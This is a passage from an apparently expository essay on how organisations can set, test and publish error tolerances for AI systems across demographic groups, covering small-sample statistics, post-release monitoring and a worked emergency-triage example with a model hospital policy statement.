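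The contrast is weaker for other risks, because regulators usually estimate them instead of measuring them. EPA's most exposed person is a hypothetical person who breathes the highest predicted concentration of benzene around the clock for 70 years. An AI developer could define a similar person, such as a patient with a worsening asthma attack who acts on a chatbot's first answer, and use tests to estimate that person's risk.

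The developer's estimate would be more likely than EPA's to be too low. EPA deliberately chooses assumptions that exaggerate exposure, and scientists can predict how pollution spreads. A model's worst errors, however, may fall on a group that nobody thought to test. A developer therefore needs a larger margin between its test results and its limit than a polluter does.

An error tolerance also has to apply to a particular use of a model, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. An invented sentence is a nuisance in a podcast transcript, but in a medical record it could lead to the wrong treatment. EPA likewise sets its benzene standards for particular kinds of plant.

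The safety regulators' numbers are hard to apply elsewhere because they concern deaths, cancers and doses, but their structure is easier to copy. A bank could cap each customer's annual risk of a wrongful account freeze at 1 in 1,000, report how many customers fall into each band of risk, and keep reducing the total number of wrongful freezes even when every customer is below the cap. In the earlier example, the cap would rule out the system that puts a group at a risk of 6 in 1,000, even though that system makes fewer errors overall. The bank would still have to justify its choice of 1 in 1,000.

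A chatbot can change several times a year, and test results for one version may not hold for the next. One version of GPT-5.1 handled difficult mental health conversations worse than its predecessor, so testing only the predecessor would have made the new version look better than it was. Under FDA's draft, a manufacturer may not need a new clinical study if a change doesn't affect the oximeter's optics, signal processing or algorithm. Retraining a model changes the algorithm, so by the same reasoning the developer should measure the worst-served groups again before releasing the new version.

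## How much testing shows that a group is within tolerance?

A developer that limits every group's false positive rate to 1% also has to show that each group is within the limit. A test covers only some of a group's members, so a good result may be luck. Luck matters more when the test includes few members of a group, and the groups that most need protection are often small.

### The rule of three

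Suppose a system makes no errors in n independent tests on members of one group. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, an evaluator can rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is approximately

p = 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications can be 95% confident only that the complication rate is below about 3%. A developer needs about 300 error-free tests on a group's members to show that the group's error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

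To test a 1% limit on false negatives, all 300 tests must be on members of the group who have the condition. If 5% of the group have it, finding 300 of them requires testing about 6,000 members. If the group makes up 2% of all patients, a random sample of patients would have to include about 300,000 people, so recruiting directly from the group requires testing far fewer people.

### Testing many groups

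With many groups, some will pass by luck. If 50 groups all had a true error rate of exactly 1%, each would have a 5% chance of getting through 299 tests without an error, and the chance that at least one did so would be 92%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% among the groups, so that each has only a 0.1% chance of passing by luck. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a zero-error formula that works at any level of confidence. For m groups it becomes

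n = ln(0.05/m) / ln(1 − p)

With 50 groups and a limit of 1%, each group needs about 690 error-free tests, or roughly 34,000 in total. The number per group rises slowly as groups are added, to about 920 for 500 groups.

The correction matters if the developer will rely on each group's result separately, for instance by releasing the system only for the groups that pass. No correction is necessary if the developer will release the system only when all 50 groups pass, because a group above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The whole system therefore has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing.

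However, a good system would almost never pass such a test if a single error in any group meant failure. With a true error rate of 0.1%, a group has a 74% chance of having no errors in 299 tests, but the chance that all 50 groups have none is less than one in a million.

The limits for separate groups also overstate the overall risk. If 50 groups of equal size each pass 299 tests without an error, the upper limit on each group's error rate is 1%, but the nearly 15,000 tests together put the overall error rate below about 0.02%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds the overestimate.

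### When some errors occur

Every error raises the number of tests needed. These are the numbers that show, with 95% confidence, that one group's rate is below 1%:

| Errors found | Tests needed | Error rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 0.59% |

A developer should therefore plan a test that allows a few errors. Suppose each group gets 1,049 tests and may have up to five errors. If 50 groups each have a true error rate of 0.1%, there is about a 96% chance that all of them pass. But a group with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail about 43% of the time. To pass reliably, a system needs either an error rate well below the limit or a much larger test.

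The developer must also fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose the true error rate is 1%. A developer that runs 299 tests and, after a single error, adds another 174 to reach 473 has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise that chance more.

Drug researchers plan for this problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the risk of 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases anyway, which would raise the upper limit to about 19 in 1,000. They therefore added comparison groups of patients who did not receive the drug, to see whether the drug made liver problems more common.

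### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

Evaluators often compare groups instead, and treat a system as fair if the difference is not statistically significant. The National Physical Laboratory uses this as one of its criteria for calling a face-matching system equitable, and its test included only 60 Black women. The Home Office also described its replacement algorithm as having "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

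A significance test starts from the assumption that two groups have the same error rate, and rejects it only if the results would be surprising were it true. With few people, hardly any result is surprising enough. Suppose a system makes 3 errors on 60 members of a small group (5%) and 12 on 600 other people (2%). The difference is not significant, but the small group's true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Even if the true rate were 4%, twice the rate for everyone else, there would be a 9% chance of seeing no errors among the 60.

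A system is therefore more likely to meet the criterion when the test is small. For example, an evaluator who recruits fewer Black women is more likely to find no significant difference and call the system equitable.

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, show how quickly groups shrink when they are defined by several characteristics at once. They used a test set of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes to evaluate a model that predicts who will soon return to hospital. The test set included 2,689 women, 620 of whom were aged 80 or over, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, 8 had fewer than 10 patients. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in false negative rates between the groups, but concluded that the samples were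 too small to establish whether the model worked equally well for everyone.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof, so a system tested on too little data fails instead of passing. The evaluator first sets the largest acceptable gap, called the margin, and then assumes that the true gap is at least that large. The system passes only if the results are strong enough to reject this assumption. A *non-inferiority test* does the same in one direction, checking only that the group does not fare worse by more than the margin.

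The evaluator calculates a confidence interval for the gap and checks whether all of it lies within the margin. In the example of 60 people, the small group's error rate is 3 percentage points higher, and the 95% upper limit on the gap is about 8 points. The system would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points, but the gap is also not significantly different from zero, so the test was too small to show either a gap or its absence.

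If two groups have true error rates p₁ and p₂ that are equal, the number of people needed in each for an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test is roughly

n = 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / margin²

With error rates of 5%, this comes to:

| Margin | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | about 240 |
| 2 percentage points | about 1,500 |
| 1 percentage point | about 5,900 |

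Halving the margin quadruples the number of people who must be tested. If one group had only 60 people, an evaluator could expect to rule out only gaps above about 7 points, even with unlimited data on the other group. The FDA's draft limits for pulse oximeters already work like an equivalence test, since a manufacturer must show with statistical confidence that the difference in performance between skin tones is below a stated figure.

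The margin depends on a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable, and no statistical method can settle that. An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make almost any system pass.

### Learning about small groups from larger ones

Some methods use data on other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. The simplest is *partial pooling*, which moves each group's measured rate towards the overall rate:

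estimate = overall rate + w × (group's rate − overall rate)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of people tested in the group, σ² is the variance of a single result, and τ² is the variance of true rates between groups. Suppose the overall error rate is 10%, so that σ² is 0.09, and true rates typically differ from it by 5 points, so that τ² is 0.0025. If a system makes 3 errors on a group of 10 people, w is about 0.22 and the estimate is 14%, compared with the observed 30%. If it makes 300 errors on a group of 1,000, w is about 0.97 and the estimate is just above 29%.

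The *structured regression* of Herlihy and colleagues is more flexible. It predicts each group's error rate from separate effects for ethnicity, age and sex, from clinical information such as earlier hospital visits, and from a term for the group itself. A penalty shrinks these effects and removes those the data don't support. An estimate for elderly Hispanic women can draw on results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other elderly people. The method made estimates for small groups much more accurate, though simpler partial pooling methods did about as well. It also narrowed confidence intervals by up to 20%, and a 20% narrowing is about what an evaluator would gain from testing 56% more people.

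*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to organisations that use the same model. Clients of one speech recognition company, for example, could share each group's average error and sample size without sharing any recordings. The method uses other clients' results as a starting point for each client's estimates, and sets how much to pool using a formula that estimates the resulting error.

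In a test on a speech recognition model, with the recordings divided among 20 simulated clients, SureMap's estimates were 2 to 3.5 times as accurate as those from measuring each group separately. A client working alone would need roughly 4 to 12 times as much data to get the same improvement. In another test, on a model trained to predict incomes in California and applied to 50 other US states and territories, SureMap typically doubled the accuracy of the estimates but reduced it in two places.

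SureMap assumes that the errors in the measured group averages follow a bell curve and that individual results have the same variance in every group. The second assumption is false for yes-or-no errors, because the variance is about four times as high in a group with a 30% error rate as in one with a 5% rate. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. They also warn that pooling biases the estimates towards smaller disparities and could make a system look fairer than it is.

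In the example above, pooling would make the group with 3 errors in 10 appear to meet a limit of 15%, mostly because other groups did well. If its members really face a 30% risk, pooling hides the failure that the limit should catch. Pooled estimates are better suited to deciding which groups to test further. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) makes the related point that Bayesian models may estimate a group's results more accurately but do not support the same statistical and ethical assessment as a confidence interval.

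### Checking hundreds of groups at once

When there are many groups, testing the worst-off ones together takes fewer people than looking for a gap in each one. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that reliably detecting a gap in any single one of many equal-sized groups takes a random sample that grows in proportion to the number of groups. The paper proposes testing conditional value at risk instead, which here means the average gap among the worst-off share of groups. The sample then needs to grow only with the square root of the number of groups, so four times as many groups require about twice as many people.

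Their test looks at pairs of people from the same group. The chance that both get an error is the square of the group's error rate. Suppose half the groups have an error rate of zero and half have 20%. Both members of a pair then get an error 2% of the time, compared with 1% if every group had the average rate of 10%. The evaluator only needs a sample large enough to include some people from the same group, so they don't have to measure every group. If they can choose which groups to sample and test two people from each, the number of people they need no longer depends on how many groups there are, provided that no single group has much weight.

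These results describe how the required sample grows but don't give its actual size. The proven limit also rises steeply as the gap gets smaller, so the method is most promising when there are very many groups. The method can only distinguish no gap at all from an average gap above a chosen size. It can also miss a single badly served group, so passing the test cannot show that each group is within tolerance. For example, with 1,000 equal-sized groups, the worst-off 5% are 50 groups. If one of them has a gap of 30 points and the other 49 have none, the average gap across the 50 is only 0.6 points.

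Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, keep the original question and calculate limits that hold for all the groups together. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Measure how far each group's error rate is from a target, such as the overall rate.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, allowing repeats, and measure the gaps again.
3. Record the largest change in any group's gap, adjusted for the group's size.
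4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, and find the value that the largest change stays below in 95% of the samples.
5. Use this value, converted back for each group's size, as the margin of error.

Overlapping groups share people, so their results tend to be wrong together. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, the procedure accounts for this. It can also cover infinitely many groups, such as every possible age range, if simple rules define them. The test cases must be a random sample, and the guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, limits that should have held 90% of the time held 84% of the time with 100 cases and about 90% with 1,600.

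Many groups that are within tolerance will still not be certified. In the same simulation, a related procedure that certifies groups against a preset limit was given 100 cases and certified only 15% of the groups that were truly within the limit. It certified 41% with 400 cases and 71% with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging groups that may exceed the limit, because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one. They limit the expected share of flags that are wrong, for instance to 10%. They applied this standard to the COMPAS ratings of 6,781 defendants, looking for groups with a false positive rate at least 5 points above average. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, so a comparison by race alone would have missed part of the problem.

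Evaluators who test a group only after noticing a bad result for it will find too many false problems. *meval*, a set of software tools for medical imaging (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), therefore tests every eligible group and corrects for the number of tests. The user sets a minimum group size, which avoids unreliable results but leaves the smallest groups unchecked. In Adu Bonsu's audit of intensive-care models, heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest vulnerability score, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

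### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a range instead of a single answer, and makes the range wide enough to contain the truth a chosen share of the time. Suppose a developer wants 90% *coverage*, so that the range is wrong no more than 10% of the time. The developer runs the model on 99 patients whose outcomes are known, sorts the model's errors by size and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 6 points, the range for each new patient extends 6 points either side of the model's prediction. A new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

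The guarantee requires new patients to resemble the earlier ones, and it holds only on average. If a tenth of patients have 50% coverage and the rest have 94.4%, the average is still 90%.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found a shortfall of this kind in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. They used data on 400 people from one study and 658 from another to predict brain measurements and test scores up to four years ahead. Coverage averaged 6.1 percentage points below the target for high-risk clinical groups, such as people with severe symptoms or a genetic risk. The average shortfall for demographic groups was zero, but coverage was about 5 points too low for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low for those with little education.

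Giving each group its own range can help, but only if the group is large enough. A range based on n patients can cover at most n/(n + 1) of new ones, so five patients can provide no more than 83% coverage, and 95% coverage takes at least 19. More data does not help if a single range for everyone is too narrow for a group whose outcomes are harder to predict. Zhong and colleagues combined the two approaches. They gave each group its own range, reused the data more efficiently, and never let a group's range be narrower than the one for everyone. In the smaller study, with a target of 90%, coverage was as follows:

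| High-risk group | One range for all | Separate ranges | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a risk gene | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| Severe symptoms | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Aged 80 or over | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Non-white | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |

These figures are imprecise because each row is based on only 40 to 103 visits. The improvement also came with a range about twice as wide for people with severe symptoms, which makes the forecast less useful to a doctor. Coverage stayed below the target for some rare combinations, such as people with both the risk gene and severe symptoms.

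### Missing, wrong and repeated data

All these methods require knowing who belongs to each group. Herlihy and colleagues left out patients with missing demographic information, while Adu Bonsu put patients of unknown race in a combined "Unknown/Other" category. Leaving people out can hide errors. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, and the system makes 8 errors on the 800 whose ethnicity is on record and 10 on the other 200. The measured rate is 1%, but the true rate is 1.8%. With a category for unknowns, testers can at least see that their error rate is 5%, though not which groups they belong to.

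Guessing people's group, as US lenders do from surnames, tends to make gaps in error rates look smaller. If one group has an error rate of 10%, another has 2%, and 80% of the people assigned to each really belong there, the measured rates will be 8.4% and 3.6%, so a gap of 8 points will look like 4.8. The measured gap could be too small or too large if the guesses and the system tend to fail on the same people, for instance those with unusual names.

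Mistakes in the answer key limit what a test can show. If a system is wrong 1% of the time on yes-or-no questions and the key is independently wrong 2% of the time, the system and the key will disagree on about 3% of cases. More testing cannot then show that the system meets a 1% limit unless the evaluator corrects the key. If the key measures the wrong thing, as when medical costs stood in for patients' needs, a larger test makes the evaluator more confident in a misleading result.

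Repeated tests on the same people provide less information than the same number of tests on different people. Herlihy and colleagues also used a speech dataset with 4,282 clips from only 105 speakers. If a system transcribed every clip correctly, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.07% based on clips but about 3% based on speakers. The truth depends on how similar one person's results are. With m tests per person and a correlation of r between them, the equivalent number of independent tests is

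total tests / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With about 41 clips per speaker and a correlation of 0.3 between clips from the same speaker, the 4,282 clips give only about as much information as 330 independent ones. Several photos of one face, or many versions of one medical scenario, also give less information than the same number of independent cases. Sutariya and Petersen kept only one chest X-ray per patient, though mainly to reduce the risk of wrong labels.

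### Monitoring after release

Both a system and the people it serves can change after release, so the developer has to keep checking. Complaints are a poor way to estimate error rates because many people don't notice errors or don't report them. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to classify how common a side effect is, and recommends the rule of three for side effects that did not occur in trials.

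A developer can instead review a random sample of decisions from each group every month. Suppose a group's error rate rises from 1% to 3%:

| Decisions reviewed a month | Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm at 1% | Chance of an alarm at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 or more | about 2% | 35% |
| 400 | 9 or more | about 2% | 85% |

With 100 reviews a month, the developer would take almost three months on average to notice that the error rate had tripled. If each group has a 2% chance of a false alarm each month, its chance of at least one over a year is about 20%. With 50 groups, the developer should expect about one false alarm a month. The developer should therefore respond to an alarm by first reviewing a larger sample from that group.

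The sample must also include cases that the system did not flag, because reviewing only flagged cases can reveal false positives but not how many cases the system missed. A bank learns about wrongly frozen accounts when customers complain, but it may never find out which of the payments it approved were fraudulent.

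## What should a written error tolerance say?

A written error tolerance sets the highest error rates an organisation will accept, explains why, and commits the organisation to act if the system exceeds them. Without it, an organisation can measure every group's error rate and still have no rule for what to do when a rate is too high. AI companies currently publish mostly test results.

### What organisations publish now

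In 2019 researchers, most of them at Google, proposed *model cards*, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. In 2021 Barocas and colleagues noted that few well-known disaggregated evaluations came from developers, perhaps because companies don't usually disclose them. They thought model cards might lead companies to disclose more of them.

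OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives results for a particular group and for particular situations, but does not set limits alongside them. It has separate safety scores for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm and eating disorders. In simulated office work, when the model had its default instructions to ask before risky actions, the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes was 3.0% overall, 4.5% for data leaks and zero for destructive actions.

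If a company doesn't state a limit, readers can't tell whether a bad result mattered to it. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model covered in the same card, scored 3.8 points lower than its predecessor on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. OpenAI links the drop to shorter answers but does not say how large a drop would have stopped the release.

Companies can also stop reporting a result. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 had a chapter on bias, which covered its tests for fairness towards the user. None of the ten main chapters in the card for GPT-6 Astra is about bias.

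Anthropic described the overall results of its safety tests for Claude Mythos 5.1, which also covered bias, as mixed compared with the previous model. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

A tolerance for uneven errors would link a test result to a required action, as the thresholds that AI companies set in advance for dangerous capabilities do. For example, GPT-6 Astra reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI calls "Critical", so the company had to strengthen its safeguards even for internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has sections on the tests the company uses to assess such levels.

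The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it is now revising. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework, explicitly does not prescribe a risk tolerance. Where no guidelines exist, NIST says organisations should define a reasonable tolerance, and should safely stop using a system if its risks are unacceptable. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. That definition fits a company risking its own money better than a hospital, where patients bear most of the risk.

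For face recognition and other biometric systems, ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024) sets international requirements for measuring and reporting gaps in error rates between groups. Testers can report the gap between two groups as a difference or a ratio. With more groups, they can divide the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. For rates of 1%, 1% and 8%, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8, or 2%, which gives a result of 4. Rates a hundred times lower would also give 4, although the errors would harm far fewer people. The standard is meant to guide measurement and reporting, so a buyer still has to decide what error rates to accept.

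### A statement for a hospital

Suppose an emergency department treats 100,000 patients a year, of whom 10,000 need treatment within an hour. Patients describe their symptoms at a screen when they arrive, and an AI model either sends them straight to a clinician or tells them to wait. The hospital could publish this statement:

1. *Error.* The model makes a severe error if it tells a patient to wait who needs treatment within an hour. Two doctors who do not know the model's advice judge each case from the full record, and a third settles disagreements.
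2. *Denominator.* We count every patient who needed treatment within an hour, including those the model referred to a nurse and those who left before anyone saw them.
3. *Overall limit.* We accept severe errors for at most 2% of these patients, or 200 a year. The model may also send ahead at most 20% of the patients who could have waited.
4. *Group cap.* We accept severe errors for at most 4% of any listed group. The list covers age, sex, ethnicity, combinations of these, disability, language, and dangerous conditions that are easy to miss, such as a worsening asthma attack.
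5. *Worst-off patients.* The average risk among the worst-off 5% of patients must not exceed 6%.
6. *No levelling down.* We will not narrow a gap by giving the better-served group worse care. If we have to move staff from one group to another, we will publish how many errors we expect this to cause and prevent.
7. *Reasons.* Nurses working without the model missed 2.35% of urgent patients last year, and 4% in the group they served worst. We also considered hiring more nurses.
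8. *Evidence.* We treat a limit as met only if the 95% upper bound on the error rate is below it. If a group's measured rate is within the cap but its upper bound is not, we may use the model for that group for up to two years while we collect data, provided that it misses no more of these patients than nurses did.
9. *Groups not tested.* Our test included only nine urgent patients who use sign language. The model made no errors on them, but its true error rate could be as high as 28%. A nurse will assess these patients.
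10. *Suspension.* If a group's errors in one month reach a number set in advance, we suspend the model for that group. If the year's 200 errors run out early, we suspend it for everyone. A suspended model may still send patients ahead, but a nurse assesses everyone else.
11. *Remedies.* We will tell patients about any severe error, treat the resulting harm free of charge and pay compensation without requiring them to prove negligence.

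The denominator needs this much detail because a hospital could otherwise improve its figures by losing track of patients. Someone who gives up waiting and has a heart attack at home may never appear in the hospital's records, so staff have to contact patients who leave. The model could also refer all its hard cases to nurses and look nearly perfect on the rest. Counting referred patients in the denominator prevents this, as long as a wait of more than an hour for the nurse counts as an error.

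The limit on false alarms in clause 3 is necessary because a model that sent every patient ahead would make no severe errors, but urgent patients would still wait in the same queue as everyone else.

NIST recommends comparing AI systems with a human baseline but warns that this is hard to do systematically, since people and machines perform tasks differently. The comparison should also include options without AI. In its comments on a 2022 draft of the framework, the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, asked NIST for more guidance on whether to build or deploy a system at all. If the hospital could use the model's budget to hire enough nurses that they missed only 1% of urgent patients, it would have a weak case for the model even if the model met every limit in the statement.

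The suspension clause commits the hospital to act on what monitoring finds. *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) argues that oversight of AI often ends with a report, and proposes fixed levels of readiness and escalation so that a bad result changes how an organisation may use the system. The number of errors that triggers a suspension has to depend on the group's size. For a group with 50 urgent patients a month, the hospital could suspend the model if it made four or more errors in a month. If the model's true error rate for the group were 2%, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the true rate were 8%, it would trigger a suspension in about 57% of months.

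### Passing the overall limit and failing a cap

Before using the model, the hospital tests it on last year's records, when nurses did all the triage. These are the results for urgent patients:

| | Patients | Missed by nurses | Missed by model | Model's error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks for themselves in the local language | 9,000 | 198 | 108 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Uses an interpreter | 600 | 21 | 48 | 8.0% | 10.1% |
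| Has a carer who speaks for them | 400 | 16 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 235 | 168 | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The model passes the overall limit of 2% and misses 67 fewer patients than the nurses did. But it misses more than twice as many interpreter users as the nurses did, and its 8% error rate for that group is double the cap. It also fails the limit for the worst-off 5% of patients. Interpreter users make up 6% of patients, so the average risk among the worst-off 5% must be at least 8%. That limit would have revealed a problem even if nobody had listed interpreter users as a group, provided that the records showed who used an interpreter.

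The hospital has several options:

- *Refer the group to a person.* If nurses assess interpreter users and the model handles everyone else, the expected number of misses falls to 141 (108 + 21 + 12). If interpreter users also make up 6% of all patients, that means about 16 assessments a day. At ten minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours of nurses' time a year.
- *Restrict what the model may do.* The hospital could let the model send patients ahead but have a nurse assess everyone else, as in a suspension. An urgent patient would then have to wait only if both the model and the nurse missed the problem. On these records, no group could do worse than with nurses alone, and there would be at most 141 misses in total. However, the hospital would save much less of the nurses' time, and nurses might become less careful if they expected the model to catch urgent cases.
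- *Collect data.* The developer may find that translation removes details the model needs, which would be easier to fix than a general weakness. The hospital also needs more data on patients with carers, whose measured rate is within the cap but whose upper bound is not. If the rate stays at 3%, it will take about 1,100 such patients to show that the cap is met, and this hospital would need almost two more years to reach that number.
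- *Withdraw the model.* This would be expected to spare 27 interpreter users a year but cause 94 more misses among other patients. It makes sense only if the hospital cannot refer interpreter users to nurses or restrict the model.

The nurses' error rate for interpreter users was 3.5%, with an upper bound of 5.0%, so the hospital can't show that nurses meet the cap either. It should still refer these patients to nurses, who missed fewer than half as many of them as the model did. A stricter hospital could replace the 4% cap with a rule that no group may fare worse than it did under nurses, which would set the limit for interpreter users at 3.5%.

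### Dividing duties between developer and deployer

The developer of this model may sell it to many hospitals, and the same model can meet a limit in one and exceed it in another. Suppose its error rate is 8% for interpreter users and about 1.3% for everyone else wherever it is used:

| Interpreter users among urgent patients | Overall error rate | Within the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | Yes |
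| 6% | 1.7% | Yes |
| 30% | 3.3% | No |

A developer therefore cannot guarantee an overall error rate for every customer. It can publish each group's rate and sample size, and each hospital can then work out what overall rate to expect from its own mix of patients. NIST notes that developers often don't know how customers will use a system, while customers may not realise that their use creates risks the developer did not foresee. A developer may also measure risk differently from its customers, or keep its methods to itself. The two could divide the work like this:

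| | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | States which uses it has tested and supports | Sets the overall limit and the caps |
| Testing | Publishes errors and sample sizes for each group | Tests the model on its own patients, with its own staff |
| Small groups | Combines results from many hospitals | Shares its results with the developer |
| New versions | Repeats the group tests and gives notice of changes | Keeps the old version until it has checked the new one |
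| Failures | Warns all customers about a problem found at one | Suspends the model and compensates patients |

The hospital needs its own test partly because error rates can differ between hospitals. Barocas and colleagues add that a laboratory test leaves out the decisions of a system's operators. If nurses at one hospital tend to overrule the model when a patient looks ill, patients there may be safer than the developer's figures suggest.

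Contracts should make these duties enforceable. A hospital that can't get error rates by group from its supplier can't check its caps before using the model on patients. Public authorities in Britain have a legal reason to insist, since the court in Bridges held that a supplier's secrecy does not excuse them from investigating bias.

A company that offers its own chatbot to the public is both developer and deployer, so it has both sets of duties. It cannot set an error limit for every possible use, but it can set limits for a few situations where errors do the most harm, such as conversations with suicidal users. To check whether it stays within those limits, it would need error rates from real use. OpenAI has done something similar for disallowed content, estimating how often GPT-5.5 produces it in conversations that resemble real traffic.

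### Who should have a say?

NIST says in its framework that an organisation's governing authorities can determine its risk tolerance, while senior leaders set the tone for managing risk. This makes someone accountable, but those people rarely suffer from the errors themselves. The ACLU wanted the framework to address the conflict between profit-seeking organisations and an unequal society whose members tolerate risk differently. NIST also notes that a system can harm people who don't use it.

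Patients can contribute most to decisions about how bad an error is and which groups to list. Patients who use interpreters might explain that a long wait is worse for them because they cannot easily tell anyone that their symptoms have changed. Statisticians are better placed to decide how many patients a test needs.

Giving every group a veto would go too far. One group could then block a model that prevents many errors for other patients, even if the hospital could make the model safe for that group by referring its members to nurses. But advice alone may change little. Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients about its fraud model, then piloted it despite the council's sharp criticism. As a compromise, the hospital could show the test results to representatives of the groups with the highest error rates before it sets the caps, and publish a reply to each of their objections.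 The hospital's board would still make the final decision.

### Objections to publishing limits

NIST acknowledges that organisations can game risk measures or oversimplify them. A hospital could merge a badly served group with a larger one, or pressure its doctors to classify fewer missed patients as urgent. Keeping the error limit secret would not prevent this, because the people with the most reason to manipulate the figures work for the hospital or the developer and would know the limit anyway. It would also make the manipulation harder for outsiders to notice. A better safeguard is to publish the limits and definitions but let an independent evaluator choose the test cases and keep them secret. The evaluator could also check some groups that are not on the published list.

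Lawyers may worry more about liability. A patient's lawyer could present the 4% cap as proof that the hospital expected to harm people and went ahead, and any breach of the cap as proof of negligence. The most open organisations would face this risk first. But a hospital that has tested its model already knows the error rates, and a court can often order it to disclose them. A written explanation of why the model was safer than the alternative could then help its defence. Publishing such statements also has precedents. The reading list for NIST's guidance on risk tolerance, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, includes a statement of risk appetite that a US bank regulator issued in 2019, although a regulator has less to fear from lawsuits than a hospital. If fear of liability still stopped hospitals from publishing their tolerances, lawmakers could require all of them to do so, so that openness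 would no longer put a hospital at a disadvantage.

The moral objection to a tolerance is that it permits harm. Once the hospital has accepted 200 severe errors a year, staff may treat the 150th as normal. Google's error budgets work somewhat like this, since developers may use what remains to release new versions. That is reasonable when the errors are web pages that fail to load, but a hospital should not treat 50 unused errors as permission to experiment on patients. It can reduce this danger by treating the limit as a ceiling, as British safety regulators do, and still preventing errors wherever reasonably practicable when the total is below it. It can also lower the limit each year as results improve.

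Refusing to set a number would not protect patients either. The hospital had no stated tolerance in the year the nurses missed 235 urgent patients, so in practice it tolerated however many misses occurred.
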